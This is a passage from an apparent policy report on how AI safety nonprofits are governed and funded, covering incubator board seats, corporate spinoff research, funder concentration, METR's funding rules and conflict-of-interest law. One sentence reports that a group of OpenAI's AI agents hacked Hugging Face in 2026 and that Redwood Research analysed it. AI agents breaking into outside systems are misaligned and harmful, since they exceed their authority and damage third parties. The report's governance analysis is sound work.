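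The same confusion could easily arise over an AI safety group that starts to sell a product. Suppose it spent its whole $3 million budget on safety research, and after becoming a company it spends $6 million out of $15 million. Research has fallen from 100% of the budget to 40%, which looks like drift, but spending on it has doubled. Anyone checking a converted organization for drift should ask for both the share and the dollar amount, and should look at what the research is about, since the company could relabel product development as research.

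### Companies that spin off a division

A company that spins off a division usually gives shares in the new company to its own shareholders. The parent may keep some shares, and some of its directors may sit on both boards. Feldman's *Dual Directors and the Governance of Corporate Spinoffs* studies these "dual directors" as a way for the parent to manage its relationship with the new company.

Some continued involvement seems to help. *Examining the Performance Effects of Post Spin-Off Links to Parent Firms* (Semadeni and Cannella, 2011) examined how the parent's oversight and ownership after the split related to the new company's share performance, using 142 companies spun off between 1986 and 1997. New companies benefited from some links to the parent, but those with too many did worse.

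This is an association, and the direction of cause is uncertain. A parent may keep a closer watch on a division that was already struggling, in which case the division's weakness would explain the links. Still, a new company plausibly gains from a few people who know its business, and loses if its managers have to satisfy their former bosses on every decision.

Subsidiaries seem to do worst when the parent keeps a large minority stake. *Is There Shareholder Expropriation in the United States?* (Atanasov, Boone and Haushalter, 2010) compared publicly traded American subsidiaries with similar companies. Where the parent owned a large minority stake, the subsidiary had worse operating results than its peers, and the median one traded at a 23% discount to them. Subsidiaries in which the parent held a majority, or had sold everything, showed no such gap.

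A simple example suggests why a minority stake might be worst. Suppose, leaving taxes aside, that a parent persuades its subsidiary to pay it $1 million too much for a service.

| Parent's position | Its share of the subsidiary's loss | Its net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Owns 80% | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Owns 30%, with influence on the board | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Has sold everything and has no influence | None | None, because it can't arrange the deal |

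The parent with a 30% stake has enough influence to arrange the deal and bears little of the cost. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that some parents behave opportunistically toward their subsidiaries. But parents choose how much to keep, and one that expects trouble at a subsidiary might sell down to a minority stake. The discount may therefore partly reflect problems that predate the sale.

Research on Japanese subsidiaries supports the general idea. *Agency Costs, Mispricing, and Ownership Structure* (Chernenko, Foley and Greenwood, 2010) found that outside shareholders did badly after a subsidiary's shares began trading if the parent had more scope to take value from it. The researchers attribute this partly to exploitation and partly to parents being more willing to sell shares in such a subsidiary when investors will overpay, so some of the later losses may come from the high starting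 price. Charities have no equivalent of this mispricing.

The example in the table also applies to charities. An incubator with two of five board seats owns no part of the new organization, so if it overcharges by $1 million, it keeps the whole amount and bears none of the loss. Its financial incentive to overcharge is therefore stronger than that of the parent with 30%. But the incubator has no owners to enrich, and it presumably started the new charity because it wanted the work done. It would overcharge only if it cared more about its own budget than about the cause both organizations serve. That can happen when an incubator is short of funds, but the temptation is weaker than it is for a company.

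### What a single shared director passes on

Most studies of shared directors can't tell whether a director carries ideas from one board to another or whether similar companies choose the same people. *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions* (Shi, 2025) addresses this problem by using mandatory retirement. Many American companies require directors to retire at a fixed age, often 72, so when a shared director reaches that age and leaves, the link between two companies breaks for a reason that has little to do with either company's plans. If the companies then copy each other less, the director was probably responsible for some of the copying.

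Shi studied eight kinds of decision at pairs of listed companies with exactly one director in common. Sharing a director made a company more likely to copy the other's decision to start paying a dividend (by 0.27%), issue new shares (0.64%), make a large dividend increase (1.01%) or split its shares into smaller units (1.07%). Estimates for the other four decisions were too uncertain to support a conclusion. As a check, Shi looked at periods after the link had ended, when a director's age should no longer matter, and found no effect.

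These effects are real but small. In most cases, sharing a director doesn't lead one company to do what the other has done. Copying was stronger when the director had served for a long time and weaker when the director was busy with other boards. It was also stronger on boards made up mainly of outsiders, perhaps because outsiders know less about the company and rely more on what they hear elsewhere.

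Charity boards consist mostly of outsiders, so they might be more open to this kind of influence than the average company's board. But a director who sits on many boards may pass along less between any two of them, so counting Anthony Aguirre's links across eight boards probably overstates how much he passes along as a director.

Shared directors can spread good decisions as well as bad ones. Shi found that companies generally earned unusually good returns after copying a decision that investors had welcomed at the first company, and poor returns after copying one that investors had disliked. This supports the worry that AI safety groups that share directors will make the same mistakes, but it also means that one group's good financial controls could reach another through a director who has seen them work.

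Shi's study covers the weakest kind of tie in this field, a person who happens to sit on two boards. The companies were not linked as parent and former division, and the shared directors did not represent anyone. A director appointed by an incubator, who may also work for it, could have a much larger effect.

### How far the comparisons carry

| Study | Tie between the organizations | What the researchers measured | Kind of evidence |
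|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General | Shared or appointed boards, service contracts, leases | Conflicts and weak financial controls | Selected cases |
| Mersland and Strøm | Not examined | Loan size and type of borrower | Association, with some correction for reverse causes |
| D’Espallier and colleagues | Conversion, with or without a founder's stake | Interest, costs and loan size | Before-and-after estimate |
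| Semadeni and Cannella | Parent's oversight and ownership | Share performance | Association |
| Atanasov and colleagues | Parent's share of ownership | Operating results and market value | Association |
| Shi | One shared director, no parent | Copying of financial decisions | Causal estimate |

The best causal evidence is about the weakest kind of tie between a founding body and the organization it founded. Nobody has randomly assigned board seats to founding bodies, and the closest substitute for random assignment, a mandatory retirement age, is rare among small charities.

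**Conflicts of interest.** The charter school cases carry over best to AI safety nonprofits because the same conflict can arise in any field. If the same people choose the supplier, approve the contract and work for the supplier, the buyer has lost its main protection against a bad deal. The sums would usually be smaller for a research charity, which could survive somewhat overpaying its former host for administration. Its staff and its freedom to publish are more valuable, and an auditor who checks invoices won't notice if the host takes advantage of those.

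Such problems would also be harder to find among AI safety groups. Federal auditors reviewed the schools' contracts because public money was involved. If a small charity is funded by private donations, an outsider may never read its contract with the body that founded it unless a donor asks.

**Mission drift.** Microfinance gives some reason to expect that a charity will change after it becomes a company, though some of the change may benefit the people it was meant to serve. It provides no measured evidence that a founder's board seat either prevents or causes drift. A seat could plausibly help, since someone who helped write the mission is likely to notice when the organization abandons it. But founders also change their minds. An incubator that came to favor faster AI development could use its seats to push a cautious research group in the same direction, while every vote still appeared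 loyal to the founder's vision.

AI safety work is also harder to count than microfinance lending. Microfinance researchers could count borrowers, even if they disagreed about what the numbers meant, while experts may disagree about whether an AI paper is safety research at all.

None of these studies measured whether an organization felt free to contradict its founder, which is what readers of AI safety research would most like to know. The corporate studies measured share prices and operating results, but a listed company can do well for its shareholders while following its parent's wishes. A research charity can likewise do excellent work overall while avoiding subjects that would embarrass its founder.

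Companies also have outside checks that charities lack. Investors who distrust a parent company can sell their shares, and everyone can see the resulting discount. A charity has no share price that would fall if its board became too dependent on the founding body. Donors can stop giving, but a young AI safety group may have only two or three large donors, and they may know it through the founding body.

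The evidence that retained control can help also comes mostly from companies. Semadeni and Cannella found benefits from a limited number of links to the parent company, which fits the common experience that a new organization needs advice and introductions while it hires its own staff. Majority-owned subsidiaries perform normally, which suggests that even strong control need not do damage when the controller also bears most of the consequences. A fiscal sponsor is in a roughly similar position, since it is legally responsible for its projects and suffers when one fails.

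An incubator with two of the five board seats has influence without that responsibility. It is closer to the minority parents in the American study than to a sponsor or a founder that has left entirely. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the other three directors should be most careful about contracts with the incubator. They should negotiate these contracts themselves and get a price from another supplier before signing.

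## Dependence on a few funders

The other directors of a new organization can outvote an incubator that holds two board seats, but they can't stop a funder that provides most of the budget from declining to renew its grant. In AI safety, that funder is often Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

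### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, with estimates of what they gave to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Staff forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Manifund's estimate from announced plans |
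| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target in old hiring materials |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | Target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Published main round |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Forecast for its first round |
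| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Private communication |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million | Various |

By these figures, Coefficient provided 72% of the listed money in 2025 and would provide 54% in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, provided 6% in 2025 and would provide 3.5% in 2026.

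The fall in Coefficient's share depends on other funders' plans. If Coefficient gives its $1 billion and everyone else gives half of what Manifund expects, Coefficient's share will be 70%, hardly lower than in 2025.

Coefficient's $409 million is the sum of public grants from two of its funds. One of these covers catastrophic risks in general, so the total may include some work on other subjects. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) instead reports commitments, which may cover several years of spending. Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up institutions) were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. If $351 million were used instead of $409 million, Coefficient's share for 2025 would be 69%.

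Manifund's list leaves out government programs, AI companies' spending on their own safety teams and most direct gifts from individuals. Some of the listed money goes to universities and companies, and a little appears twice because some funders give to others on the list.

The blog post *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives a much lower estimate of Coefficient's share, 30–40% of all tracked funding. But it puts Coefficient's AI safety funding since 2017 at about $336 million, which is less than Coefficient committed in 2025 alone. Coefficient's share of philanthropic funding seems more likely to be between half and three-quarters.

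The funders also overlap. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's 2026 main round and is paying $29.0 million of its $63.1 million. Part-time recommenders evaluate applications for that round, and about 40 other people each have roughly $400,000–$500,000 for faster grants. Some of Moskovitz's money therefore reaches groups that Coefficient's staff might have rejected. This protects the field against one team's poor judgment, but not against a fall in Moskovitz's fortune.

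### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl index measures concentration as the sum of squared shares. If an organization gets 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of its income from four funders, its index is

0.60² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.42.

The index is 0.20 for five equal funders (5 × 0.20²) and 1 for a single funder. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. The organization has four funders, but its index of 0.42 is equivalent to about 2.4 equal funders.

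The index treats each funder as a separate source, but two funders may have made their money from the same company's stock. If the 60% and 20% funders both did, a crash in that stock could hit 80% of the budget. Treating them as one source raises the index to 0.80² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.66, equivalent to about 1.5 equal funders.

For the funders on Manifund's list, the index was about 0.54 in 2025, equivalent to fewer than two funders of equal size. It would be about 0.33 in 2026, equivalent to about three, if everyone's plans worked out.

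An individual organization's funding can be far more concentrated than the field's. Resolution, the large alignment group launched in 2026, began with an index of 1. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient as Resolution's only initial funder and says the group hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources later. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among FAR.AI's main supporters, but having several funders doesn't guarantee a low index. Four funders giving equal amounts would produce an index of 0.25. If one gave 85% and the others 5% each, the index would be 0.73.

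### Influence without a board seat

A funder's decision whether to renew a grant can determine how many people an organization employs, and a large grant can leave the organization more dependent on that funder than a modest one would. In 2026 Coefficient's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years to help the research group Epoch roughly triple its capacity. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a general grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, which is probably the first of three yearly payments. To keep the same staff after the three years, Epoch will need a similar sum again, and few other funders could provide it. SFF would have to spend more than a third of a round the size of its 2026 main round on Epoch.

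Very few people make these decisions. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Faster approval helps groups that would otherwise wait months, as Coordinal's founders did. But a research director may have to persuade only two people, and will probably keep their preferences in mind.

Coefficient also influences what applicants propose. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post for its AI teams, describes grant investigators "steering and reshaping" proposals. It also describes identifying gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them. In September 2026, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million to start new AI safety organizations. Coefficient is therefore an incubator as well as a funder, and it can influence what its new organizations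 do without holding a board seat.

Coefficient Giving also influences where other donors give. By October 2025, it was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Donors with little time may treat a Coefficient grant as proof of quality and a rejection as a warning.

In the comments on the recruiting post, a Coefficient grantmaker explained why groups that Coefficient considers good may still need money. They may want other funders, have received a Coefficient grant too recently for staff to consider another, or have a renewal waiting in a queue. Their next project may also fall below Coefficient's bar, which is the only one of these reasons that counts against a group's plans.

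Many grantees try to keep Good Ventures' share of their budget below half. Under a strict 50% limit, each dollar from another donor lets the group accept one more dollar from Good Ventures. If a group at the limit loses an outside donor who gave $500,000, it must also turn down $500,000 from Good Ventures unless it finds a replacement. A smaller donor can therefore have more influence than its grant alone would give it.

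Groups may also change their behavior because they expect a funder to object. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant to the researcher John Wentworth over public statements that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The company that runs its grant rounds says it doesn't want to support people who spread calls for violence, or work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. The second rule is vague, so a campaign group that hopes for a grant next year has to guess how harsh its criticism can be, and the safest course is to tone it down.

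A dominant funder can also do damage by being wrong, because other funders can fill only part of any gap left by one with 70% of the money. Coefficient admitted in 2025 that it had been slow to recognize that advances in AI were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making independent grants in the meantime. It also said that Good Ventures was not well placed to fund some conservative groups that might do good work on AI policy.

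Coefficient has been recruiting other funders, and has sometimes matched their gifts to encourage grantees to diversify their funding. It provides so much of the field's money partly because other rich people have given little. A forum version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) remarked that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, all the big funders had been in the field for a long time. AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

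### FTX and the Center for AI Policy

FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 suddenly removed one of the field's few large donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that AI safety lost about $32 million a year in grants. The post doesn't break this figure down, so it is only a rough guide. The estimated loss is close to the $33 million that SFF gave in 2023. Some groups never received money that FTX had promised them, and Effective Ventures had to pay back what it had received from FTX in 2022.

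Losing a donor also increases the shares of those that remain. If the 20% funder in the earlier example leaves, the other three provide 75%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the remaining budget. The index rises from 0.42 to 0.59, while the budget falls by a fifth.

Redwood Research develops ways to keep AI models under control even if they try to resist. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop was probably less severe than it looks, because American charities often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor commits to it. Redwood kept operating by drawing on its savings, without which a one-year gap between large grants could have closed it.

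The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws, including mandatory audits of the most advanced models. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, said in a public appeal that CAIP had been unable to get money from "traditional donors" and would have to shut down if it didn't raise more within 30 days. He said that its staff, which averaged about six people, had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, and that in three cases an office had accepted CAIP's changes to a draft bill.

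Green-Lowe argued that funders concerned about AI put too much into research and too little into advocacy. Funders have reasons to be cautious about advocacy. Clumsy lobbying can turn an issue into a partisan fight or lock in a bad law, while a failed research project mostly wastes money. CAIP was also a 501(c)(4) organization, which can lobby freely but can't offer donors a charitable deduction. Many foundations don't give to such groups.

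CAIP also had internal problems. It hired too quickly, put some staff in the wrong jobs, and lost two members of its founding team early. Not all funders were hostile to it, since SFF had supported it more than once. CAIP's meetings are evidence of effort, but none of the three bills it helped edit became law, in a Congress that passed very little.

CAIP may have closed because several funders independently reached the same reasonable judgment, because they shared a preference for research, or because they took each other's refusals as evidence against funding it. An outsider can't tell which, and CAIP couldn't easily find out because it had so few other places to apply.

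### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's best-known attempt to influence an organization through a board seat began in March 2017, when it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

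Open Philanthropy (2017) said it was mainly paying for the relationship. It thought OpenAI might become extremely important if advanced AI arrived early, and it wanted to help shape how OpenAI approached safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and serious study of future policy problems. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger partnership in response.

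Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year, was very large for the field. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that total AI safety spending was about $9 million in 2017. But OpenAI had other backers and could have managed without the grant. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the real benefit to OpenAI was the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk, so Open Philanthropy was contributing its reputation as well as its money.

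It is hard to establish what the board seat achieved. A commenter in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* says that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is difficult to show what difference any one director makes. The commenter also rejects the idea that the grant created OpenAI. Critics still call the grant a serious mistake because OpenAI became one of the companies driving the race to build more powerful AI. But OpenAI might have done that without Open Philanthropy's money, and perhaps with less attention to safety.

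In connection with the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. When Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy, he wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that people were confused about his role in its grants, and that this was a particular problem because he was married to the president of a major AI company. He joined Anthropic in January 2025.

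Coefficient's influence over Epoch doesn't depend on a board vote, because Epoch would struggle to replace $22.7 million a year. Open Philanthropy did have a vote on OpenAI's board, but OpenAI could have replaced Open Philanthropy's funding.

### METR's rules on money

The evaluator METR has tried harder than most groups to avoid relying on the companies it assesses. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of the leading ones or at those employees' direction. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding program housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, pooled funds and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

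This is stricter than METR's earlier policy. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from AI company employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. Under that rule, a fall in AI companies' share prices could still have threatened nearly half of METR's budget.

The new rule makes fundraising harder because it excludes many of the people who understand METR's work best and can afford to support it. Barnes wrote that fundraising limits METR's recruiting to some degree, because AI companies offer such high pay. Even with the rule, METR isn't entirely independent of the companies it studies. It uses large amounts of free computing from them, and it can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets it. A company that disliked a report could withdraw that access even if it had never given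 METR money.

Donors who invest in AI companies are another difficulty. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, has recommended grants to METR, and Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. A rule about employees doesn't by itself exclude a donor who owns shares in the company.

### What research on other nonprofits says

There is only modest evidence that having many sources of income makes nonprofits financially stronger, though fundraisers often recommend it. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Chiako Hung and Mark Hager pooled 40 studies and found a small positive association between diversified revenue and financial health. Jiahuan Lu and colleagues also found only small effects in another meta-analysis that year.

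William Foster and Gail Fine's *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (2007) looked at American nonprofits founded since 1970 that had grown to at least $50 million in annual revenue. Most had grown by concentrating on one type of funding, such as government contracts or individual donations, and becoming good at raising it.

A nonprofit can depend on one type of funding without depending on one funder. A charity with 50,000 small donors gets all its money from individuals, but no single donor could close it by withdrawing. A research group funded entirely by Coefficient depends on both one type of funding and one funder. Foster and Fine also studied only nonprofits that had become large, so their sample would leave out any that relied on one type of funding and collapsed when it ended.

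Studies of diversification typically compute the Herfindahl index over broad categories of income, such as donations, fees and investments, so a group with ten foundation grants can get the same score as a group with one. An organization can also be solvent because it never says anything its funder dislikes, so financial health doesn't show independence.

Finding more funders also takes time that a small team may not have. Suppose each grant takes 60 hours a year for the application, calls and reports. Raising $1 million through ten grants of $100,000 would then take 600 hours, or nearly a third of one person's working year, compared with 60 hours for a single grant. That's a lot of time for a team of four to spend on independence, but it seems like little for a team of 40 that assesses AI companies.

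### New money from AI companies

In 2026 the field's largest funder was growing quickly, and much larger sums seemed to be coming. According to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. That was about twelve times what Redwood had spent in 2024, when it reported almost no revenue. Coefficient's grantmakers later recommended at least $70 million more over two years.

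In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyze the hack. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that groups like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. He also thought that governments move too slowly to build this kind of expertise and that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves.

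Redwood is a good argument for large grants from a single funder. An investigator with tens of millions of dollars from sources other than OpenAI can risk offending it. Ten small donors might have made Redwood's funding less concentrated but left it with too little money to do the work. The argument holds only while the funder has no stake in the companies under investigation.

Berger expects a great deal of new money to come from those companies' shareholders. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that planned stock market listings, mainly of Anthropic and OpenAI, would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger said that if the owners gave away a tenth of this each year, the total would be around $40 billion annually. The projection depends on the listings, share prices and how quickly people give. Most of the money would presumably go to causes other than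 AI safety.

But if even 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than the roughly $1.85 billion Manifund expects from all 13 funders in 2026. Wealth tied to AI companies, including the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, would then make up about 58% of the combined total.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* put the pledge at up to $37.8 billion, based on reports of their shareholdings and the company's valuation at the time. The co-founders named no recipients, but they have long-standing ties to the movement that built Coefficient, and Smith describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic executives. Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said he had no idea how much Anthropic's donors would give through Coefficient, because each of them will decide individually.

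Donations from Anthropic employees could make the field's funding look much more diverse than it is. If 20 employees each give 5% of a group's budget, its Herfindahl index is 0.05, where 1 means a single funder. But if they all still hold their wealth in Anthropic stock, the index by source of wealth is closer to 1. Stan (2026) warns in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If a damaging report about Anthropic lowered its share price, it would also reduce what these donors could give to the groups that write such reports.

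Donors can remove much of this financial risk by selling their shares and putting the cash into a foundation, so that a fall in the share price no longer reduces what they can give. But someone who spent five years at Anthropic may still sincerely believe that it is the most responsible AI company, and prefer to fund researchers who agree. An evaluator that relied on such donors would also have trouble convincing people that a harsh report about OpenAI was impartial, however careful the work.

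However, AI company employees disagree with one another, and some criticize their employers more harshly than most outsiders do. Their knowledge also makes them good at spotting promising research. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) says that many of its best regrantors, people who choose grants with other donors' money, have worked at AI companies. The report lists $143,000 for Timaeus in 2023 among its regrantors' early successes. Timaeus became part of Resolution three years later. Manifund now wants AI company employees to contribute part of the money themselves.

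Financial ties to a company also don't necessarily lead to favorable judgments. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, gets most of its funding from Tallinn, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic still ranks first, which may be fair or slightly generous, but the downgrades show that SaferAI was willing to criticize a company in which its main donor had invested.

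Some funders are trying to keep their distance from AI companies. Coefficient said in October 2026 that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that their policy grants don't depend on those companies' success. This covers Coefficient's own investments but not the wealth of new donors who give through it. Astralis goes further and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. But its $100 million target for 2026 is about 5% of the money on Manifund's list.

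Some groups can reasonably accept donations from AI wealth. A team proving theorems about alignment has less to fear from a donor whose wealth comes from Anthropic than a team deciding whether Anthropic's next model is safe to release does. An evaluator that accepts such money could treat everyone whose wealth depends on one company as a single funder and limit their combined share to, say, 20% of its budget. If they all stopped giving at once, it would have to cut up to a fifth of its spending, which would hurt but probably wouldn't force it to close.

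## Conflict-of-interest rules and how well they work

An evaluator that refuses all money from AI companies can still have a director who owns shares in one, or who works for an incubator the evaluator is about to pay. Charities have six main tools for handling such conflicts, most of which depend on directors being willing to enforce a rule against a colleague.

| Tool | What triggers it | Who enforces it | How it tends to fail |
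|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A yearly form, a new interest or a coming vote | The chair or secretary | Colleagues hear about the conflict and carry on |
| Recusal | A decision in which a director has a conflict | The other directors | Too few directors remain |
| Independent majority | Each appointment | Whoever appoints directors | The definition of "independent" is too narrow |
| End date on a retained seat | A date or event in the governing document | The other directors, or a court | The same person stays on under another title |
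| Separate or advisory board | The launch of a project or subsidiary | The host's board | It has the same members, or no power |
| Outside approval | A deal with a related body, often above a set size | A regulator, court or funder | The approver sees only what the parties provide |

### What the law requires

US federal tax law doesn't require a charity to have a conflict-of-interest policy. A charity that files Form 990 must state whether it has one and whether its directors declare their interests every year, but it can answer no and keep its exemption.

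The tax on excess benefits is a stronger deterrent. It applies to the insider who got too good a deal, and a director who knowingly approved the deal can owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000. A charity can protect itself by having directors without a conflict approve the deal in advance, compare it with market prices and record their reasons. The IRS then has to show that the price was unfair.

This tax does little to protect a new organization from its former host, because the regulations generally don't treat another 501(c)(3) charity as an insider. If a research group overpays the charity that incubated it by $1 million, the overpayment probably isn't an excess benefit unless the money ends up with an individual insider. The reporting rules have a similar gap. A charity must list organizations that control it, but board seats generally count as control only if they are a majority, so an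 incubator that fills two of five seats normally wouldn't appear on the return as a related organization.

State law covers some conflicts of interest that federal tax law does not, because directors owe a duty of loyalty no matter who is on the other side of a deal. But a state attorney general usually has to find out about the deal before enforcing that duty.

The rules in England and Wales are stricter. Trustees can't take payment or other benefits from their charity unless the law, the governing document or the Charity Commission allows it. The Commission tells trustees to identify conflicts, prevent them from affecting the decision and record what they did. Its guidance covers conflicts of loyalty as well as financial ones, though a trustee whose other role poses little risk may take part after declaring it.

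### Disclosure

Disclosure is supposed to let colleagues discount what a conflicted director says. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment testing whether people can do this. Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar they had seen only from a distance, with advice from people who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if the guess was high.

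Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about the conflict and about $24 when they did. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough, so disclosure left them worse off. The advisers may have exaggerated more after disclosure because they expected a discount, or because they felt free to mislead people who had been warned.

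A 2013 study by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. They felt less pressure when a third party disclosed the conflict or when they could decide in private. A board could apply this by having its secretary read out the conflicts and having the conflicted director leave before the discussion.

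Trustees who meet every month and have reputations to protect may behave differently from strangers guessing at coins in an experiment. Disclosure can also discourage people from taking on conflicts. In experiments that Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict often avoided it if they would have to disclose it. A director who owns shares in an AI company can likewise avoid a conflict by selling them, but an incubator's employee would have to give up a job.

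Effective Ventures (EV) had a conflict policy before FTX collapsed, but its boards didn't discuss it regularly and had no reliable way to make people report conflicts. After the collapse, EV began asking about conflicts much more often. New directors filled in forms about their investments, gifts, hospitality and close relationships, everyone got a yearly reminder, and the boards asked about conflicts at every vote.

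EV also vetted new trustees more thoroughly. Candidates declared their conflicts in response to specific prompts and listed controversies that might come up. EV checked their social media and called people who had worked with them, including some the candidates had not suggested. It also consulted a team at CEA, one of its own projects, and let project leaders object to finalists. This gave the projects some say over who would supervise them, which is a little awkward, but they may have known things that a reference check would miss.

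### Recusal and the quorum

Zachary Robinson, the chief executive of EV US, thought the reforms had changed the boards' culture. Directors often recused themselves when the stricter policy didn't require it, and one long-serving member said it had become easier to suggest recusal to a colleague. But Robinson was slightly worried that the boards had overcorrected and were losing useful advice and votes. EV US had four directors by then and EV UK had three, so even one recusal made a large difference.

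If three directors on a five-person board have a conflict and withdraw, the other two may be unable to act. When the quorum is three and recused directors don't count toward it, those two can't formally approve, reject or renegotiate the deal.

How often several directors have a conflict on the same decision depends on how closely connected they are. If each member of a five-person board has an independent 10% chance of a conflict, the chance that three or more have one is below 1%. If each has a 30% chance, which seems possible in a field with few funders and many shared employers, it rises to about 16%. Conflicts also tend to occur together, since one large funder may have ties to several directors.

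Two conflicted directors can be enough to stall a board. Suppose an incubator has two directors on a five-member board, and both recuse themselves from a vote on the incubator's payroll contract. The other three must all attend to make a quorum. If each attends 80% of meetings, all three will be there about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). The old contract may continue in the meantime, which probably suits the incubator.

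The law treats the three-conflict case differently from place to place:

- **Delaware** counts conflicted directors toward the quorum, so the other two can vote if enough people attend. Since 2025, when most of a board has a conflict, the law's protection for such deals requires approval by a committee of at least two directors without one.
- **California** is stricter when directors have a material financial interest. The board's approval then needs a majority of all directors in office, not counting the votes of those with the interest. Two out of five isn't enough, so the charity may have to ask the attorney general or a court. A lighter rule applies to directors who merely sit on both boards.
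- **England and Wales** leave much of this to the governing document. The Charity Commission's model documents exclude a conflicted trustee from the quorum, so the remaining two can't decide. They can ask the Commission to authorize the decision, or the charity can appoint more trustees.

Lowering the quorum to two for all business would let two people run the charity whenever the others were away. A special rule for conflicts is safer. It would let the directors who have no conflict decide, provided there are at least two of them and they get outside advice on the price. Robinson planned for CEA to have five directors after it left EV, partly because small boards have trouble when someone has a conflict or resigns.

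### Who counts as independent

A board with an independent majority can still act without its conflicted members, provided the definition of independence covers the right conflicts. California bars more than 49% of a nonprofit public benefit corporation's directors from being "interested persons", mainly people whom the charity has paid in the past year for work other than serving as directors, and their relatives. People paid by the charity's former host don't count, so an incubator could fill every seat on a spinout's board with its own employees and still comply.

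Some charter school rules may have had a similar gap. Apollo's mission directors, by contrast, must be independent of both its funders and the company. A spinout's definition of an independent director should exclude anyone who works or recently worked for the host, sits on its board, or relies on it for a grant.

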